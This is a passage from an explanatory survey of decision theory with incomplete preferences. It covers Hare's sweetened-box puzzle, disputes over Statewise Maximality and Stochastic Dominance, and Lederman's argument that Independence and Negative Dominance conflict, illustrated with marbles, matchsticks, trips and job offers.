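Mira may therefore take the plain gamble. But switching functions between states also affects gambles over a single good. If Mira values each additional marble equally and is neutral toward risk, she should accept an even chance of winning two marbles or losing one. Yet deferentialism lets her value a marble at 0.25 if she wins and 0.75 if she loses. The gain is then worth 0.5 and the loss 0.75, so she may refuse. Lederman shows that if her set contains all positive weights, she may refuse even a gamble with equal chances of winning a hundred units of one good and losing one. Hare rejected deferentialism and cautiously favored prospectism.

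Statewise Maximality has a similar problem, however we develop it into a theory. Lederman compares two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchsticks only | (-4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Marbles only | (0, -2) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |

Since only one good varies within each gamble, Mira should be indifferent between each gamble and its average. She prefers (0, 1) to (0, 0), so by Transitivity she should prefer the marble gamble. But switching from the matchstick gamble to the marble gamble gives her a net change of (4, -2) on Heads and (-4, 4) on Tails, and she has a gap in both cases. Statewise Maximality therefore permits her not to prefer the marble gamble. To keep Statewise Maximality, we would have to give up either Transitivity or the standard way of valuing gambles over marbles alone and matchsticks alone.

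### The case for taking either box

Bales and his co-authors, who call Statewise Maximality "Competitiveness", support it by extending ordinary reasoning about dominance. Suppose one option gives you the ski trip and a dollar in both of two states, while another gives you the ski trip in the first state and the beach trip in the second. The usual dominance principle does not apply, because it requires the first option to be at least as good in both states, and in the second state you neither prefer one prize to the other nor are indifferent between them. They think you must take the first option anyway, because it is never worse and sometimes better. They find it even more compelling that you may take an option that is never worse.

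Doody replies that having a gap between two options differs from being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent in every state, the options don't differ in any way you care about, so you may take either. But if you have a gap in every state, they do differ in ways you care about, and one may still offer better chances overall.

Hare's argument from analogy appeals to those overall chances. Suppose a single box contains the ski trip or the beach trip, depending on a coin toss, and you may take it with or without an extra dollar. Obviously you must take the dollar. Your chances of each outcome are the same as in the choice between two boxes, so if only these chances matter, you must take the sweetened box there too. Bales and colleagues deny that only the chances matter. With one box, you get the same trip whether or not you take the dollar, so you prefer the result with the dollar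 however the coin landed. With two boxes, taking the dollar also changes which trip you get, so you have no such preference.

They also point out that the analogy fails when the odds are uneven. Suppose a die replaces the coin, and the sweetened box contains the ski trip only if the die shows six. With one box, you must still take the dollar whatever the odds, but with two, prospectism now permits taking the plain one if, on some completion, the ski trip is worth over $1.50 more than the beach trip. Bales and colleagues find this mismatch surprising. But a prospectist can explain it, since the plain box now offers a five-sixths chance of skiing and the sweetened box only one-sixth, which gives you a reason to take the plain box that you did not have when the odds were even.

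Hare's other argument is that the dollar is a reason to take the sweetened box, while you know of no reason to take the plain one. Bales and his co-authors answer with a case in which this way of counting reasons goes wrong. After a fire destroys your clothes, a charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual-clothes shop, and you have a gap between the two. A coin toss determines which voucher goes into which box. The charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed Heads, a suit to both:

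| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Suit-shop voucher, suit, $1 | Casual voucher, $1 |
| Left-hand box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

You should take the left-hand box, because you would like the casual voucher together with a suit far more than anything that includes the suit-shop voucher. But if we listed your reasons item by item, they would favor the right-hand box, since both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand box contains a dollar.

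This is a good objection to listing reasons item by item but a weaker one to prospectism, which compares whole outcomes and can also favor the left-hand box. The suit is worth much more with one voucher than with the other, whereas Hare's dollar slightly improves either trip.

Miriam Schoenfield argues that you may take the plain box because, in her view, the purpose of decision theory is to help people with limited information achieve what they value. If you know that the sweetened box will not bring you anything more valuable than the plain one, a theory that requires you to take the sweetened box is "imposing requirements that transcend what we actually care about". As Doody reports her general principle, you must take an option if you know that it is more valuable than the alternative, and you may take it if you know that the alternative is not more valuable.

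Doody doubts that every version of expected utility theory satisfies this principle. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. You know that taking both would get you a thousand dollars more than taking only the opaque one. Yet evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Schoenfield's principle therefore belongs to one contested account of rational choice and cannot settle the dispute by itself. This does not refute her, since Doody thinks evidential decision theory is mistaken.

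Schoenfield also accuses her opponents of making a fetish of expected value. According to Lederman, Ralf Bader replies that we must take the sweetened box because of Stochastic Dominance alone, which does not involve expected value. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Bader argues for using stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are not comparable. Lederman notes that Wlodek Rabinowicz has also argued for the sweetened gamble.

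### A reason to take the worse prospect

Doody takes a position between the two camps. He finds no adequate argument that you may always choose an option that is never worse. But he thinks you may choose an option that is never worse *and* sometimes better than every alternative, a claim he calls the Principle of Predominance.

To see how it conflicts with prospectism, suppose you can pay 10 cents for the sweetened box or roll a die for free. If you roll a one, you get the plain box, and otherwise you get the sweetened box. Assume small sums of money matter to you in proportion to their size and independently of the trips. Either option gives you an even chance of each trip. Paying also gives you a sure 90 cents, while rolling gives you a five-sixths chance of a dollar, which is worth about 83 cents. Prospectism therefore requires you to pay.

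In five cases out of six, however, rolling gives you the same trip as paying would have, plus 10 cents. In the sixth, it gives you the other trip, and you have no preference between the two results. So rolling will probably give you a result you prefer to the one you would have got by paying, and it certainly won't give you one you prefer less. Doody argues that these are reasons to roll, whereas in the original case there was no reason to choose the plain box. Under prospectism these reasons carry no weight, because only your chances of each outcome matter, not how the options' results compare in each state.

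A prospectist can answer that such facts are not further reasons once we have counted the trips and the money. Doody also admits that a theory built on his principle would have odd results. Suppose the sweetened box contains an extra $2, and you can improve the plain box by adding either a dollar or a lottery ticket with a minute chance of winning a million. You would rather add the dollar. If you do, the plain box is never better than the sweetened one, so you have no reason to take it and should prefer the sweetened box. If you add the ticket instead, the plain box is never worse and might be much better, so you need not prefer the sweetened box. The less attractive addition therefore helps the plain box more, and your preferences over the sweetened box and the two improved versions of the plain box violate Transitivity.

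### What would your informed self prefer?

Francis and Gustafsson argue that if gaps are rational, we should reject Statewise Maximality altogether. They first give what they think is the best argument for it, which is that you would not prefer the sweetened box if you knew how the coin had landed, and since you can be certain of this in advance, you may also lack the preference now.

One defense of the second step is that you may always defer to a fully informed version of yourself. But this fails for some attitudes. Suppose one gamble gives you the ski trip plus a dollar on Heads and just the ski trip on Tails, while another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you won't be once you learn how the coin landed. Rabinowicz makes the same point.

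Francis and Gustafsson argue that it doesn't help to limit deference to positive attitudes, which describe how two options are related and not how they fail to be related. "I prefer one of these to the other" seems positive, they reply, and you know that your informed self will have this attitude to the two gambles. Limiting deference to attitudes that settle what to choose does not work either. If you can bet on Heads, bet on Tails or not bet, and each bet wins $10 or loses $11, you know that your informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but you should not bet. Anyone who appeals to deference therefore has to explain why it works for a lack of preference in particular.

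The other defense, from Schoenfield, is that we should care about gambles only because we care about their outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson agree, but ask what this means. It can't mean always taking the gamble that is more likely to give you the outcome you prefer, since a 40 percent chance of a large prize can be worth taking.

A better proposal is to weigh how much you prefer one gamble's result in each state by the probability of that state, and to count a state as neutral if you have no preference there. This supports Statewise Maximality, but it also supports a stricter principle, that you must prefer a gamble if it is never worse and sometimes better. Bales and colleagues accept the same idea in their version of dominance. Francis and Gustafsson show that it produces a cycle among three gambles, each of whose states has a one-third chance:

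| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ski trip + $1 | Beach trip | Ski trip |
| Second gamble | Ski trip | Ski trip + $1 | Beach trip |
| Third gamble | Beach trip | Ski trip | Ski trip + $1 |

The first gamble has a better outcome than the second in State 1, and you have a gap between their outcomes in the other states, so the strict principle requires you to prefer the first. It also requires you to prefer the second to the third, because of State 2, and the third to the first, because of State 3. All three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes, so Stochastic Dominance does not require any of these preferences.

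The cycle rules out defending Statewise Maximality by treating gaps as neutral. It does not refute the principle itself, which only permits you to lack a preference. Doody also rejects the strict principle because of such cycles, and claims only that you may choose an option that is never worse and sometimes better. But Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons for permitting that choice are equally reasons for preferring that option.

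Their own suggestion is that whatever favors a gamble must come from considerations that favor its outcomes. Suppose you have a gap between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened gamble | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

For fulfillment, the sweetened gamble is better on Heads and the plain gamble is better on Tails, by the same amount. For pay, the plain gamble is better on Heads, but the sweetened gamble is better on Tails by slightly more. Overall, the two gambles are equally good for fulfillment, and the sweetened gamble is better for pay. Francis and Gustafsson use similar reasoning about a job offer to argue against Negative Dominance, the principle that you prefer one prospect to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

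This explains how the sweetened gamble could be attractive even though you do not prefer its result in either state. But a defender of the plain gamble can object that letting pay on Tails offset pay on Heads already assumes that it does not matter which state a consideration applies in. Francis and Gustafsson's second argument does not rely on this assumption when the outcomes are hard to compare.

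### From easy coin flips to hard ones

You are "coin-flip indifferent" between two outcomes if you do not care which outcome goes with which of two equally likely states. If you are coin-flip indifferent between the ski trip and the beach trip, you are indifferent between the plain box and a box with the trips swapped between the states. The sweetened box is better than the swapped box in both states, so by Transitivity you must prefer it to the plain one. It remains to show that you should be coin-flip indifferent between the trips.

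The argument assumes Transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle. Under the Sure-Thing Principle, if two gambles have the same result in some states, your preference between them should be the same as if you had ruled out those states. The argument also assumes that you are coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes when one is at least as good as the other in every way you care about.

Take no trip at all as a third outcome, and suppose it is worse than either trip in every way you care about. (Francis and Gustafsson use an apple, an orange and poison.) Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

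| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ski | Beach | Nothing |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | Beach | Ski |
| Gamble 3 | Beach | Nothing | Ski |
| Gamble 4 | Beach | Ski | Nothing |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 have the same result in State 2. If we set that state aside, they differ only in which of the other two states gives you the ski trip and which gives you nothing. That is an easy comparison, so you are indifferent between them.
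2. Gambles 2 and 3 have the same result in State 3 and otherwise swap the beach trip with nothing, so you are again indifferent.
3. Gambles 3 and 4 have the same result in State 1 and otherwise swap the ski trip with nothing, so you are indifferent between these too.
4. By Transitivity, you are indifferent between Gambles 1 and 4.
5. Gambles 1 and 4 both give you nothing in State 3. By the Sure-Thing Principle, you would still be indifferent if you knew that State 3 did not obtain. You would then face an even chance of each trip, with the trips in opposite states.

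The same reasoning works for any pair of states, so you are coin-flip indifferent between the trips.

An opponent might object that the assumption about easy comparisons is nearly Stochastic Dominance itself. Francis and Gustafsson answer that only cases with gaps challenged Stochastic Dominance, and these comparisons have none. Another drawback of rejecting the assumption is that if you care which side of the coin goes with which trip, you must also care when the coin decides between one of the trips and nothing. Deferentialism has this sort of effect, since it changes how Mira may treat gambles over marbles alone.

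Another worry is that the argument makes the trips comparable after all. If it does not matter in which state the ski trip replaces nothing, the ski trip must be better than nothing by a fixed amount, and likewise for the beach trip. It seems we could then compare the two amounts. Francis and Gustafsson reply that these amounts need not lie on a single scale. Each can be the same in every state without being larger than, smaller than or equal to the other.

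The argument will not persuade critics of the Sure-Thing Principle, who object that it rules out preferences Maurice Allais thought rational. Francis and Gustafsson also concede that Transitivity may be less compelling to people who accept gaps, but they still find it more compelling than Statewise Maximality. A defender of the plain box has to give up the Sure-Thing Principle or Transitivity, or else care about how coin flips match up even where no hard comparison is involved.

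### Repairing Stochastic Dominance

The usual definition of Stochastic Dominance has a flaw when outcomes are incomparable. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, gives the example of Inga, who is looking for a coffee shop to write in. She wants good coffee and a calm atmosphere, and for her, good coffee without calm is incomparable with calm without good coffee. The Percolator has both whenever it is open, but a third of the time it is closed, and then she gets neither and loses most of the day. Quixote's is always open, but it has both only a third of the time. Another third of the time the coffee is burnt, and the rest of the time a church group fills the room.

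| Chance of something at least as good as | Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
| Both | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Good coffee only | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Calm only | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The Percolator dominates by the usual definition, but Inga should go to Quixote's if getting neither good is bad enough. Suppose getting both is worth 10 to her, getting neither is worth 0, and one of the single goods is worth 8 and the other 9, though her preferences don't determine which. Either way, Quixote's is worth 9 and the Percolator less than 7.

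The definition goes wrong because it uses only single outcomes as thresholds. This leaves out Inga's chance of getting *at least one* of the two goods, which is 1 at Quixote's and only ⅔ at the Percolator. Russell therefore replaces single outcomes with upward-closed sets, which contain everything at least as good as any of their members. One prospect dominates another, in the weak sense that allows ties, if for each such set it has at least as great a chance of landing in that set. When the outcomes are amounts of money, this agrees with the usual definition.

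Russell aims to capture what follows from two simpler ideas. The first is that a gamble is at least as good as another if it is certain to turn out at least as well. The second is that gambles with the same chances of each outcome are equally good. Suppose one gamble wins a scooter if a drawn card is red, and another wins it if the card is a club. The red gamble is not certain to do as well as the club gamble, because the card might be a club. But it is certain to do at least as well as a gamble that wins on a diamond, which has the same chances as the club gamble. Together, the two ideas therefore imply that the red gamble is at least as good as the club gamble.

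We can apply both ideas at once by cutting each prospect into equal slices of probability and trying to pair the slices one-to-one, so that each slice of the first prospect is at least as good as its match in the second. The Percolator's slices are both, both and neither, and Quixote's are both, coffee only and calm only. Neither is worse than every slice of Quixote's, so the Percolator's last slice has no match and the Percolator does not dominate Quixote's. With finitely many equal slices, a complete matching exists exactly when the first prospect passes the test with upward-closed sets.

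The sweetened box passes the repaired test. Each box has two slices, and we can match the ski trip plus a dollar with the ski trip, and the beach trip plus a dollar with the beach trip. Hare's argument from the twin uses the same rearrangement. The definition that Francis and Gustafsson state would require Inga to prefer the Percolator, so it too needs Russell's repair. However, their argument from coin flips does not depend on that definition.

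## Why Independence and Negative Dominance cannot both hold

In Hare's puzzle, you do not prefer what the sweetened box gives you to what the plain box would have given you, however the coin landed. But you do prefer one possible content of the sweetened box, the ski trip with a dollar, to one possible content of the plain box, the ski trip without it. Lederman describes a gamble that lacks even this advantage:

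| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Game | (4, -2) | (-2, 4) |
| Keeping what she has | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Mira has a gap between (0, 0) and each prize in the Hard Game. Should she prefer playing to keeping what she has?

There is a simple argument that she should. On average, the game yields one matchstick (half of 4 minus half of 2) and, by the same calculation, one marble. Because her interest in each good is steady and she is neutral toward risk, the game seems worth as much to her as (1, 1), which she prefers to (0, 0).

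The argument on the other side is just as simple. Mira does not care about coin flips as such, so if she prefers one gamble to another, something about their prizes must explain why. This suggests a principle:

- **Negative Dominance:** one prospect is preferred to another only if some outcome of the first is preferred to some outcome of the second.

Since Mira prefers neither (4, -2) nor (-2, 4) to (0, 0), Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer the game.

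Nobody disputes Negative Dominance when preferences are complete. If no outcome of A is preferred to any outcome of B, then Completeness implies that every outcome of B is at least as good as every outcome of A, and it would be absurd to prefer A. When preferences are incomplete, the principle needs a separate defense. Lederman offers one in which Mira first chooses between (0, 0), (4, -2) and (-2, 4). She has no preference among them, and we assume that she may take any of the three. We then replace this offer with a choice between (0, 0) and the Hard Game, a coin toss that picks one of the two trades for her. If she must prefer the Hard Game, her choice is now easy, even though we have only let a coin choose between two options, neither of which she preferred to (0, 0). That would make sense if she enjoyed coin tosses or was glad to avoid a decision, but neither is true of her.

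In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) give a different argument, about betterness. Suppose you know the chances, and your preferences over outcomes match what is better. If you prefer no possible outcome of one gamble to any possible outcome of another, you can't have a reason to choose the first gamble that defeats your reasons for choosing the second. So you aren't required to choose the first gamble. You would be if it were better, so it isn't better. An opponent will reply that a higher average of everything you care about is such a defeating reason.

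But averages can mislead. Lederman's Easy Game gives (4, 4) on Heads and (-2, -2) on Tails, so it has the same average as the Hard Game, (1, 1). In the Easy Game, Mira does well on both marbles and matchsticks or badly on both, and she prefers one prize to the other. In the Hard Game, she gains one good only by losing some of the other, and she never receives anything like (1, 1). If the only reason to prefer the Hard Game were its average, Lederman would reject the preference without much hesitation. An argument from a much weaker principle about averages convinced him that there is a real puzzle.

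### From one good to two

The weaker principle applies only when the prizes of a gamble differ in a single good:

- **Unidimensional Expectations:** an agent who values each good steadily and is neutral toward risk is indifferent between a gamble whose prizes differ in only one good and the average of those prizes.

For example, Mira should be indifferent between (0, 0) and a fair coin flip that wins or loses four matchsticks. Lederman considers this nearly true by definition, because it is what we mean by valuing matchsticks steadily and being neutral toward risk. The principle does not apply to the Hard Game, whose prizes differ in both goods, but together with Independence and Transitivity it implies that Mira must prefer the Hard Game to (0, 0).

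The argument changes one prospect into another in six steps, beginning with (0, 0):

| Step | Resulting prospect | Compared with the previous row | Principles used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) for certain | | |
| 1 | ½ (0, 0), ¼ (4, 0), ¼ (-4, 0) | Indifferent | Unidimensional Expectations, **Independence** |
| 2 | Die Roll: ¼ each of (4, 0), (-4, 0), (0, 4), (0, -4) | Indifferent | Unidimensional Expectations, **Independence** |
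| 3 | ¼ each of (4, 0), (-4, 4), (0, 4), (0, -4) | Preferred | **Independence** |
| 4 | Improved Die Roll: ¼ each of (4, 0), (-4, 4), (0, 4), (4, -4) | Preferred | **Independence** |
| 5 | ½ (-2, 4), ¼ (4, 0), ¼ (4, -4) | Indifferent | Unidimensional Expectations, **Independence** |
| 6 | Hard Game: ½ (-2, 4), ½ (4, -2) | Indifferent | Unidimensional Expectations, **Independence** |

1. We can think of (0, 0) as a half-and-half mixture of (0, 0) with itself. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and the coin flip for four matchsticks, so by Independence we can replace one half of the mixture with that flip.
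2. She is also indifferent between (0, 0) and a coin flip that wins or loses four marbles, so we can replace the other half with that flip. The result is the Die Roll, which we could run with a four-sided die.
3. We now compensate her when she loses four matchsticks, by giving her four marbles. She prefers (-4, 4) to (-4, 0), so by Independence she prefers the new game.
4. We also compensate her when she loses four marbles, by giving her four matchsticks. Again she prefers the result, which is the Improved Die Roll.
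5. Two prizes of the Improved Die Roll, (-4, 4) and (0, 4), have the same number of marbles. Together they amount to a half chance of a fair coin flip between them, and Mira is indifferent between that flip and its average, (-2, 4). By Independence, we can put the average in its place.
6. The other two prizes, (4, 0) and (4, -4), have the same number of matchsticks, and their average is (4, -2). Replacing them in the same way gives the Hard Game.

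By Transitivity, Mira must prefer the Hard Game to (0, 0), and Negative Dominance forbids this. Steps 3 and 4 each only improve one prize, so we could justify them by Stochastic Dominance instead, but we could not justify steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 this way.

### What the conflict depends on

The argument requires a gap only between (0, 0) and each prize of the Hard Game, not in every trade between marbles and matchsticks. It therefore applies even if a marble is always worth between a third of a matchstick and three matchsticks.

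The argument also doesn't require Mira to value each further matchstick or marble equally. Suppose she cares less about each further matchstick, so that she is indifferent between (0, 0) and a gamble for four matchsticks only when her chance of winning is 60 percent, and suppose the same is true of marbles. The first two steps then lead to a lopsided Die Roll, with a 30 percent chance of each gain and a 20 percent chance of each loss. After the same two improvements, the prizes with four marbles have a combined chance of one half, and so do the prizes with four matchsticks. She will be indifferent between the first pair and some sure trade (-x, 4), and between the second pair and some sure trade (4, -y), where x and y are between 0 and 4. So she must prefer a fair coin flip between these two trades to (0, 0). If she has a gap between (0, 0) and each trade, she violates Negative Dominance.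 In his more formal paper, Lederman proves a general result of this kind for anyone who has such sure equivalents.

She might hesitate even over gambles in a single good. Suppose she has a gap between the coin flip for four matchsticks and any sure change of less than one matchstick either way, and proportionate gaps for smaller flips and for marbles. Lederman shows that she must still prefer a coin flip between (4, -1.5) and (-1.5, 4) to a sure (-1, -1). If her set of utilities contains all positive weights, this preference violates Negative Dominance. But if a marble is worth at most three matchsticks, she also prefers (4, -1.5) itself to (-1, -1), because it gives her five more matchsticks and only half a marble less, so preferring the coin flip doesn't violate Negative Dominance. Lederman leaves open whether such hesitation could reconcile the two principles in general.

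However, the conflict requires some assumption about single goods. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to any outcome with at least as many matchsticks and at least as many marbles as Mira has now, and 0 to all others. It gives (0, 0) a utility of 1 and the Hard Game a utility of 0. An agent whose set of utility functions includes this one can satisfy Independence without preferring the game, and Lederman proves that a set containing all functions on which more of either good is never worse satisfies both Independence and Negative Dominance. But the same function ranks (0, 0) above a coin flip that wins a hundred marbles or loses one, so someone with this set cannot share Mira's steady valuation of marbles and neutrality toward risk.

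### Why swapping the prizes changes nothing

Hare's argument for the sweetened box relied on rearranging its contents between Heads and Tails so that each sweetened trip came in the same state as its plain version. If we rearrange the Hard Game in the same way, it gives (-2, 4) on Heads and (4, -2) on Tails. Mira still prefers neither prize to (0, 0), and she would keep (0, 0) in both states. Stochastic Dominance doesn't apply either, because we can't match the slices of the Hard Game with those of (0, 0) so that each slice of the Hard Game is at least as good as its partner.

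Someone who thinks you must take the sweetened box can therefore still think that Mira need not play. Lederman points out that Bader's and Rabinowicz's arguments for taking the sweetened box don't settle whether she should play. People who think you must take the box also have to choose between Independence and Negative Dominance.

Those who would let you take the plain box are already committed to keeping Negative Dominance and rejecting Independence. They accept Statewise Maximality, which covers every case that Negative Dominance covers, since an outcome that is not preferred to any outcome of the other gamble is not preferred to that gamble's outcome in the same state. Statewise Maximality therefore permits Mira to keep (0, 0). Its defenders have to reject Independence because in this setting it implies Stochastic Dominance, which they reject.

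### Preferring a game without preferring its prizes

If we keep Independence, we can represent Mira's preferences with a set of utility functions. As we saw, every function in the set gives the Hard Game the same value as its average, (1, 1), so she must prefer the game to (0, 0).

The preference is hard to explain. Lederman notes that Negative Dominance should apply only to people who prefer gambles solely because of how they rank the prizes. It should not apply to someone who loves coin tosses or likes gambles with symmetrical prizes. A defender of Independence can accept this restricted principle, but must then say that rationality requires Mira, given the gaps in her preferences, to care about some feature of the gamble as a whole, such as its average, and not only about how she ranks the prizes.

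This invites Schoenfield's accusation of making a fetish of expected value. Bader could answer this accusation in Hare's case by appealing to Stochastic Dominance, but that principle does not require Mira to play. Lederman therefore thinks the accusation fails in Hare's case but applies here. He does not regard every fetish as a fault, but he wants an explanation of why Mira would have to have this one.

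People who think apparent gaps are really vagueness can explain how Negative Dominance might fail. Suppose betterness is complete, but it is vague how much a marble is worth to Mira. If a marble is worth a third of a matchstick, the Hard Game is worth 1⅓ matchsticks, and if a marble is worth three, the game is worth 4. The game is better than (0, 0) on every way of making "better" precise, so it is definitely better. Neither prize is definitely better, because each is worse than (0, 0) on some of those ways. If rationality requires Mira to prefer only what is definitely better, then she must prefer the game but need not prefer either prize. There is nothing wrong with caring whether a gamble is definitely better. Tarsney and colleagues also find it especially natural to reject Negative Dominance on this view, though doing so rules out deferentialism.

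Lederman sees two limits to the explanation. First, someone who starts from principles about definite betterness, rather than from a given range of weights, needs to show that those principles yield such a range. His own attempt to show this assumes a version of the Archimedean axiom, which fails in many simple models, including the one in which every positive weight is acceptable. Second, and more importantly, the explanation is not available to anyone who believes that betterness itself has gaps, and many reasons for believing in gaps in preference are also reasons for believing in gaps in betterness.

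Levi's choice rule would make the preference less strange. It forbids Mira to keep (0, 0) when both trades are available, so it is unsurprising that she also prefers a coin toss between them to (0, 0). But Lederman finds it implausible to forbid keeping (0, 0) when both trades are available while permitting it when only one is.

Francis and Gustafsson defend the preference more directly, with an example about a job offer. You can choose a plain package or a mystery package, which is a fair coin flip between two others:

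| Package | Salary | Vacation | Value if a day off is worth $1,000 | Value if a day off is worth $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $160,000 | 35 days | $195,000 | $300,000 |
| Mystery, one result | $100,000 | 55 days | $155,000 | $320,000 |
| Mystery, other result | $200,000 | 5 days | $205,000 | $220,000 |
| Mystery, on average | $150,000 | 30 days | $180,000 | $270,000 |

(The last two columns are added here to show how the gaps arise.) If your preferences do not settle whether a day off is worth $1,000 or $4,000, you do not prefer the plain package to either result of the mystery package. Yet the plain package offers $10,000 more and five more days off than the mystery package does on average. If the value you place on an extra dollar or day off stays steady, Francis and Gustafsson think you would presumably prefer the plain package, and this preference violates Negative Dominance.

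Francis and Gustafsson also direct the accusation of fetishism back at Negative Dominance. On their view, the considerations that favor a gamble are those that favor its outcomes, such as pay and free time. Negative Dominance requires you to care about whether one outcome is preferred to another *overall*, over and above the considerations that make it so. They call this an "overall-ranking fetish".

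Francis and Gustafsson's second example comes from a theory of Gustafsson's about the value of populations. On this theory, a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but a large enough difference in population size makes two outcomes incomparable. Suppose one population is much smaller than the present one, another is larger by the same number of people, and both have a higher quality of life. Neither is better than the present population. But a coin flip between them has the same expected population size as the present and guarantees a higher quality of life, so they consider the flip better than the present population.

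The job offer is probably the most persuasive case against Negative Dominance, but our reaction to it may be weaker evidence than it seems. If a day off is certainly worth between about $1,333 and $3,000 to you, you prefer the plain package to both results of the mystery package, and Negative Dominance allows you to prefer it to the mystery package too. A reader who finds the choice obvious may be thinking of someone like this. The example tests Negative Dominance only for a person whose range is so wide that she cannot rank the plain package against either of the other two. A defender of Negative Dominance can add that she will never receive the average package of $150,000 and 30 days. The simple argument for the Hard Game was suspect because it, too, averaged each good separately and then compared the averages.

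This step might be easier to defend if it concerned two people instead of two goods. We could then say that a gamble is better when it offers each person better prospects. Lederman doubts that this reasoning applies to goods like marbles and matchsticks, because they don't have interests that we must respect individually.

### A theory that keeps Negative Dominance

Rejecting Independence leaves open how Mira should evaluate gambles whose prizes differ in both goods. Lederman proposes a principle that covers many of them:

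- **Good Expectations:** if, for every pair of prizes in a gamble, an agent like Mira weakly prefers one to the other, then she is indifferent between the gamble and its average.

Good Expectations includes Unidimensional Expectations, since Mira can always rank prizes that differ in only one good. It also applies to the Easy Game, because she prefers (4, 4) to (-2, -2). She must therefore be indifferent between the Easy Game and (1, 1). It does not apply to the Hard Game, because she can't rank that game's prizes.

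Lederman proves that Good Expectations, Stochastic Dominance in a repaired form like Russell's, and Negative Dominance are consistent. His proof concerns an agent who weakly prefers one outcome to another exactly when it contains at least as much of both goods. Her only preferences between gambles are those that Good Expectations, Stochastic Dominance and Transitivity require. When she can rank all the prizes of a gamble, the best prize contains at least as much of each good as the average, and the average at least as much as the worst. So if she prefers the average of one such gamble to the average of another, she also prefers the best prize of the first to the worst prize of the second. Applying Stochastic Dominance only replaces prizes with ones that are at least as good. We can therefore trace each preference for one gamble over another back to a preference for a prize of the first over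 a prize of the second, as Negative Dominance requires.

The ranking built in this proof departs from Independence at two points in the argument for the Hard Game:

- **From (0, 0) to the Die Roll:** Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and each of the two coin flips that make up the Die Roll, but not between (0, 0) and the Die Roll itself.
- **From the Improved Die Roll to the Hard Game:** she is indifferent between each half of the Improved Die Roll and the trade that replaces it, but not between the Improved Die Roll and the Hard Game.

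Only one of these departures is necessary to block the argument. The Die Roll seems a poor place to block it, since the roll only combines two flips that the agent regards as exactly as good as keeping what she has. One could rule out this departure with a further axiom: if an agent is indifferent among three prospects, she is also indifferent between mixing the first with the third and mixing the second with the third in the same proportions. Lederman does not know whether this axiom is consistent with the rest of his theory.

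The second departure is also hard to accept. Half of the Improved Die Roll is a coin flip between (-4, 4) and (0, 4). Mira finds this coin flip exactly as good as (-2, 4) when each is offered on its own, so it is unclear why it should matter which one she gets as one possible result of a larger game.

Lederman does not see how the long-standing case for rejecting Independence, which appeals to people's dislike of risk, would work here. In Allais's examples, people pay to avoid a small chance of getting nothing when they could otherwise be sure of a large prize, but accept the same extra risk when they will probably get nothing anyway. A common explanation is that they care about how secure a gamble is, which can change when it is mixed with something else. But Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and a coin flip in which she could lose four matchsticks, so she evidently does not give extra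 weight to the worst result.

Defenders of this tradition also usually say that rationality *permits* risk aversion but does not require it, so they allow a risk-neutral person to satisfy Independence. But a defender of Negative Dominance who accepts Unidimensional Expectations has to say that a risk-neutral person with Mira's gaps *must* violate Independence. Borrowing an existing theory is therefore difficult. *Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017) lists only a handful of earlier studies that both drop Completeness and weaken Independence, and Lederman links some of this work to Allais.

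Chambers and colleagues offer a more general reason to doubt Independence when preferences have gaps. They argue that the standard arguments for it rest on the assumption that people can rank all possible choices, including artificial mixtures they will never face. This is a problem for arguments that start from such a ranking, but less so for the coin-toss argument given earlier, which relies only on the idea that replacing A with B inside a mixture should matter in the same way as replacing A with B outside it. If Mira cannot rank A and B, she need not rank the mixtures either.

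Sets of utilities might still seem preferable because they form a simpler and more powerful theory. Lederman has found no comparable formula for his own theory, with one utility function or several, but he does not think the difference in strength is dramatic. When goods can come in any fraction, the space of outcomes does not meet the conditions under which the theorems described earlier guarantee a set of utilities, and he conjectures that Independence, Unidimensional Expectations and continuity are not enough to show that every gamble is worth its average.

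### Does the puzzle support Completeness?

These difficulties do not arise if Mira's preferences are complete. If a marble is worth exactly two matchsticks, for example, the Hard Game is worth three matchsticks and its Tails prize is worth six, so she prefers both the game and one of its prizes to (0, 0). One could therefore treat the puzzle as an argument that rational preferences must be complete.

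Lederman thinks the puzzle should make us somewhat more confident that rationality requires complete preferences, but not much. He has argued that rationality plausibly requires complete preferences only if betterness is complete. So the puzzle strongly supports Completeness for preferences only if it also strongly supports Completeness for betterness. In a version of the puzzle about betterness, achievement and happiness replace matchsticks and marbles, and a coin flip decides between a life with more achievement and one with more happiness. If neither life is better for Mira than her present one, the corresponding versions of Independence, Unidimensional Expectations and Negative Dominance again conflict.

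But he suggests that "better" stands for two different relations here. One holds between lives and depends on the friendship, happiness and achievement they contain. The other holds between gambles over lives, which contain only chances of these things. He compares this to money. We can tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more by counting them, but it is much harder to say which of two casino gambles is worth more, and perhaps no answer holds for everyone. This difficulty gives us no reason to doubt how we compare the bundles. Similarly, the difficulty of ranking gambles over lives may be little evidence about whether one of any two lives must be at least as good as the other.

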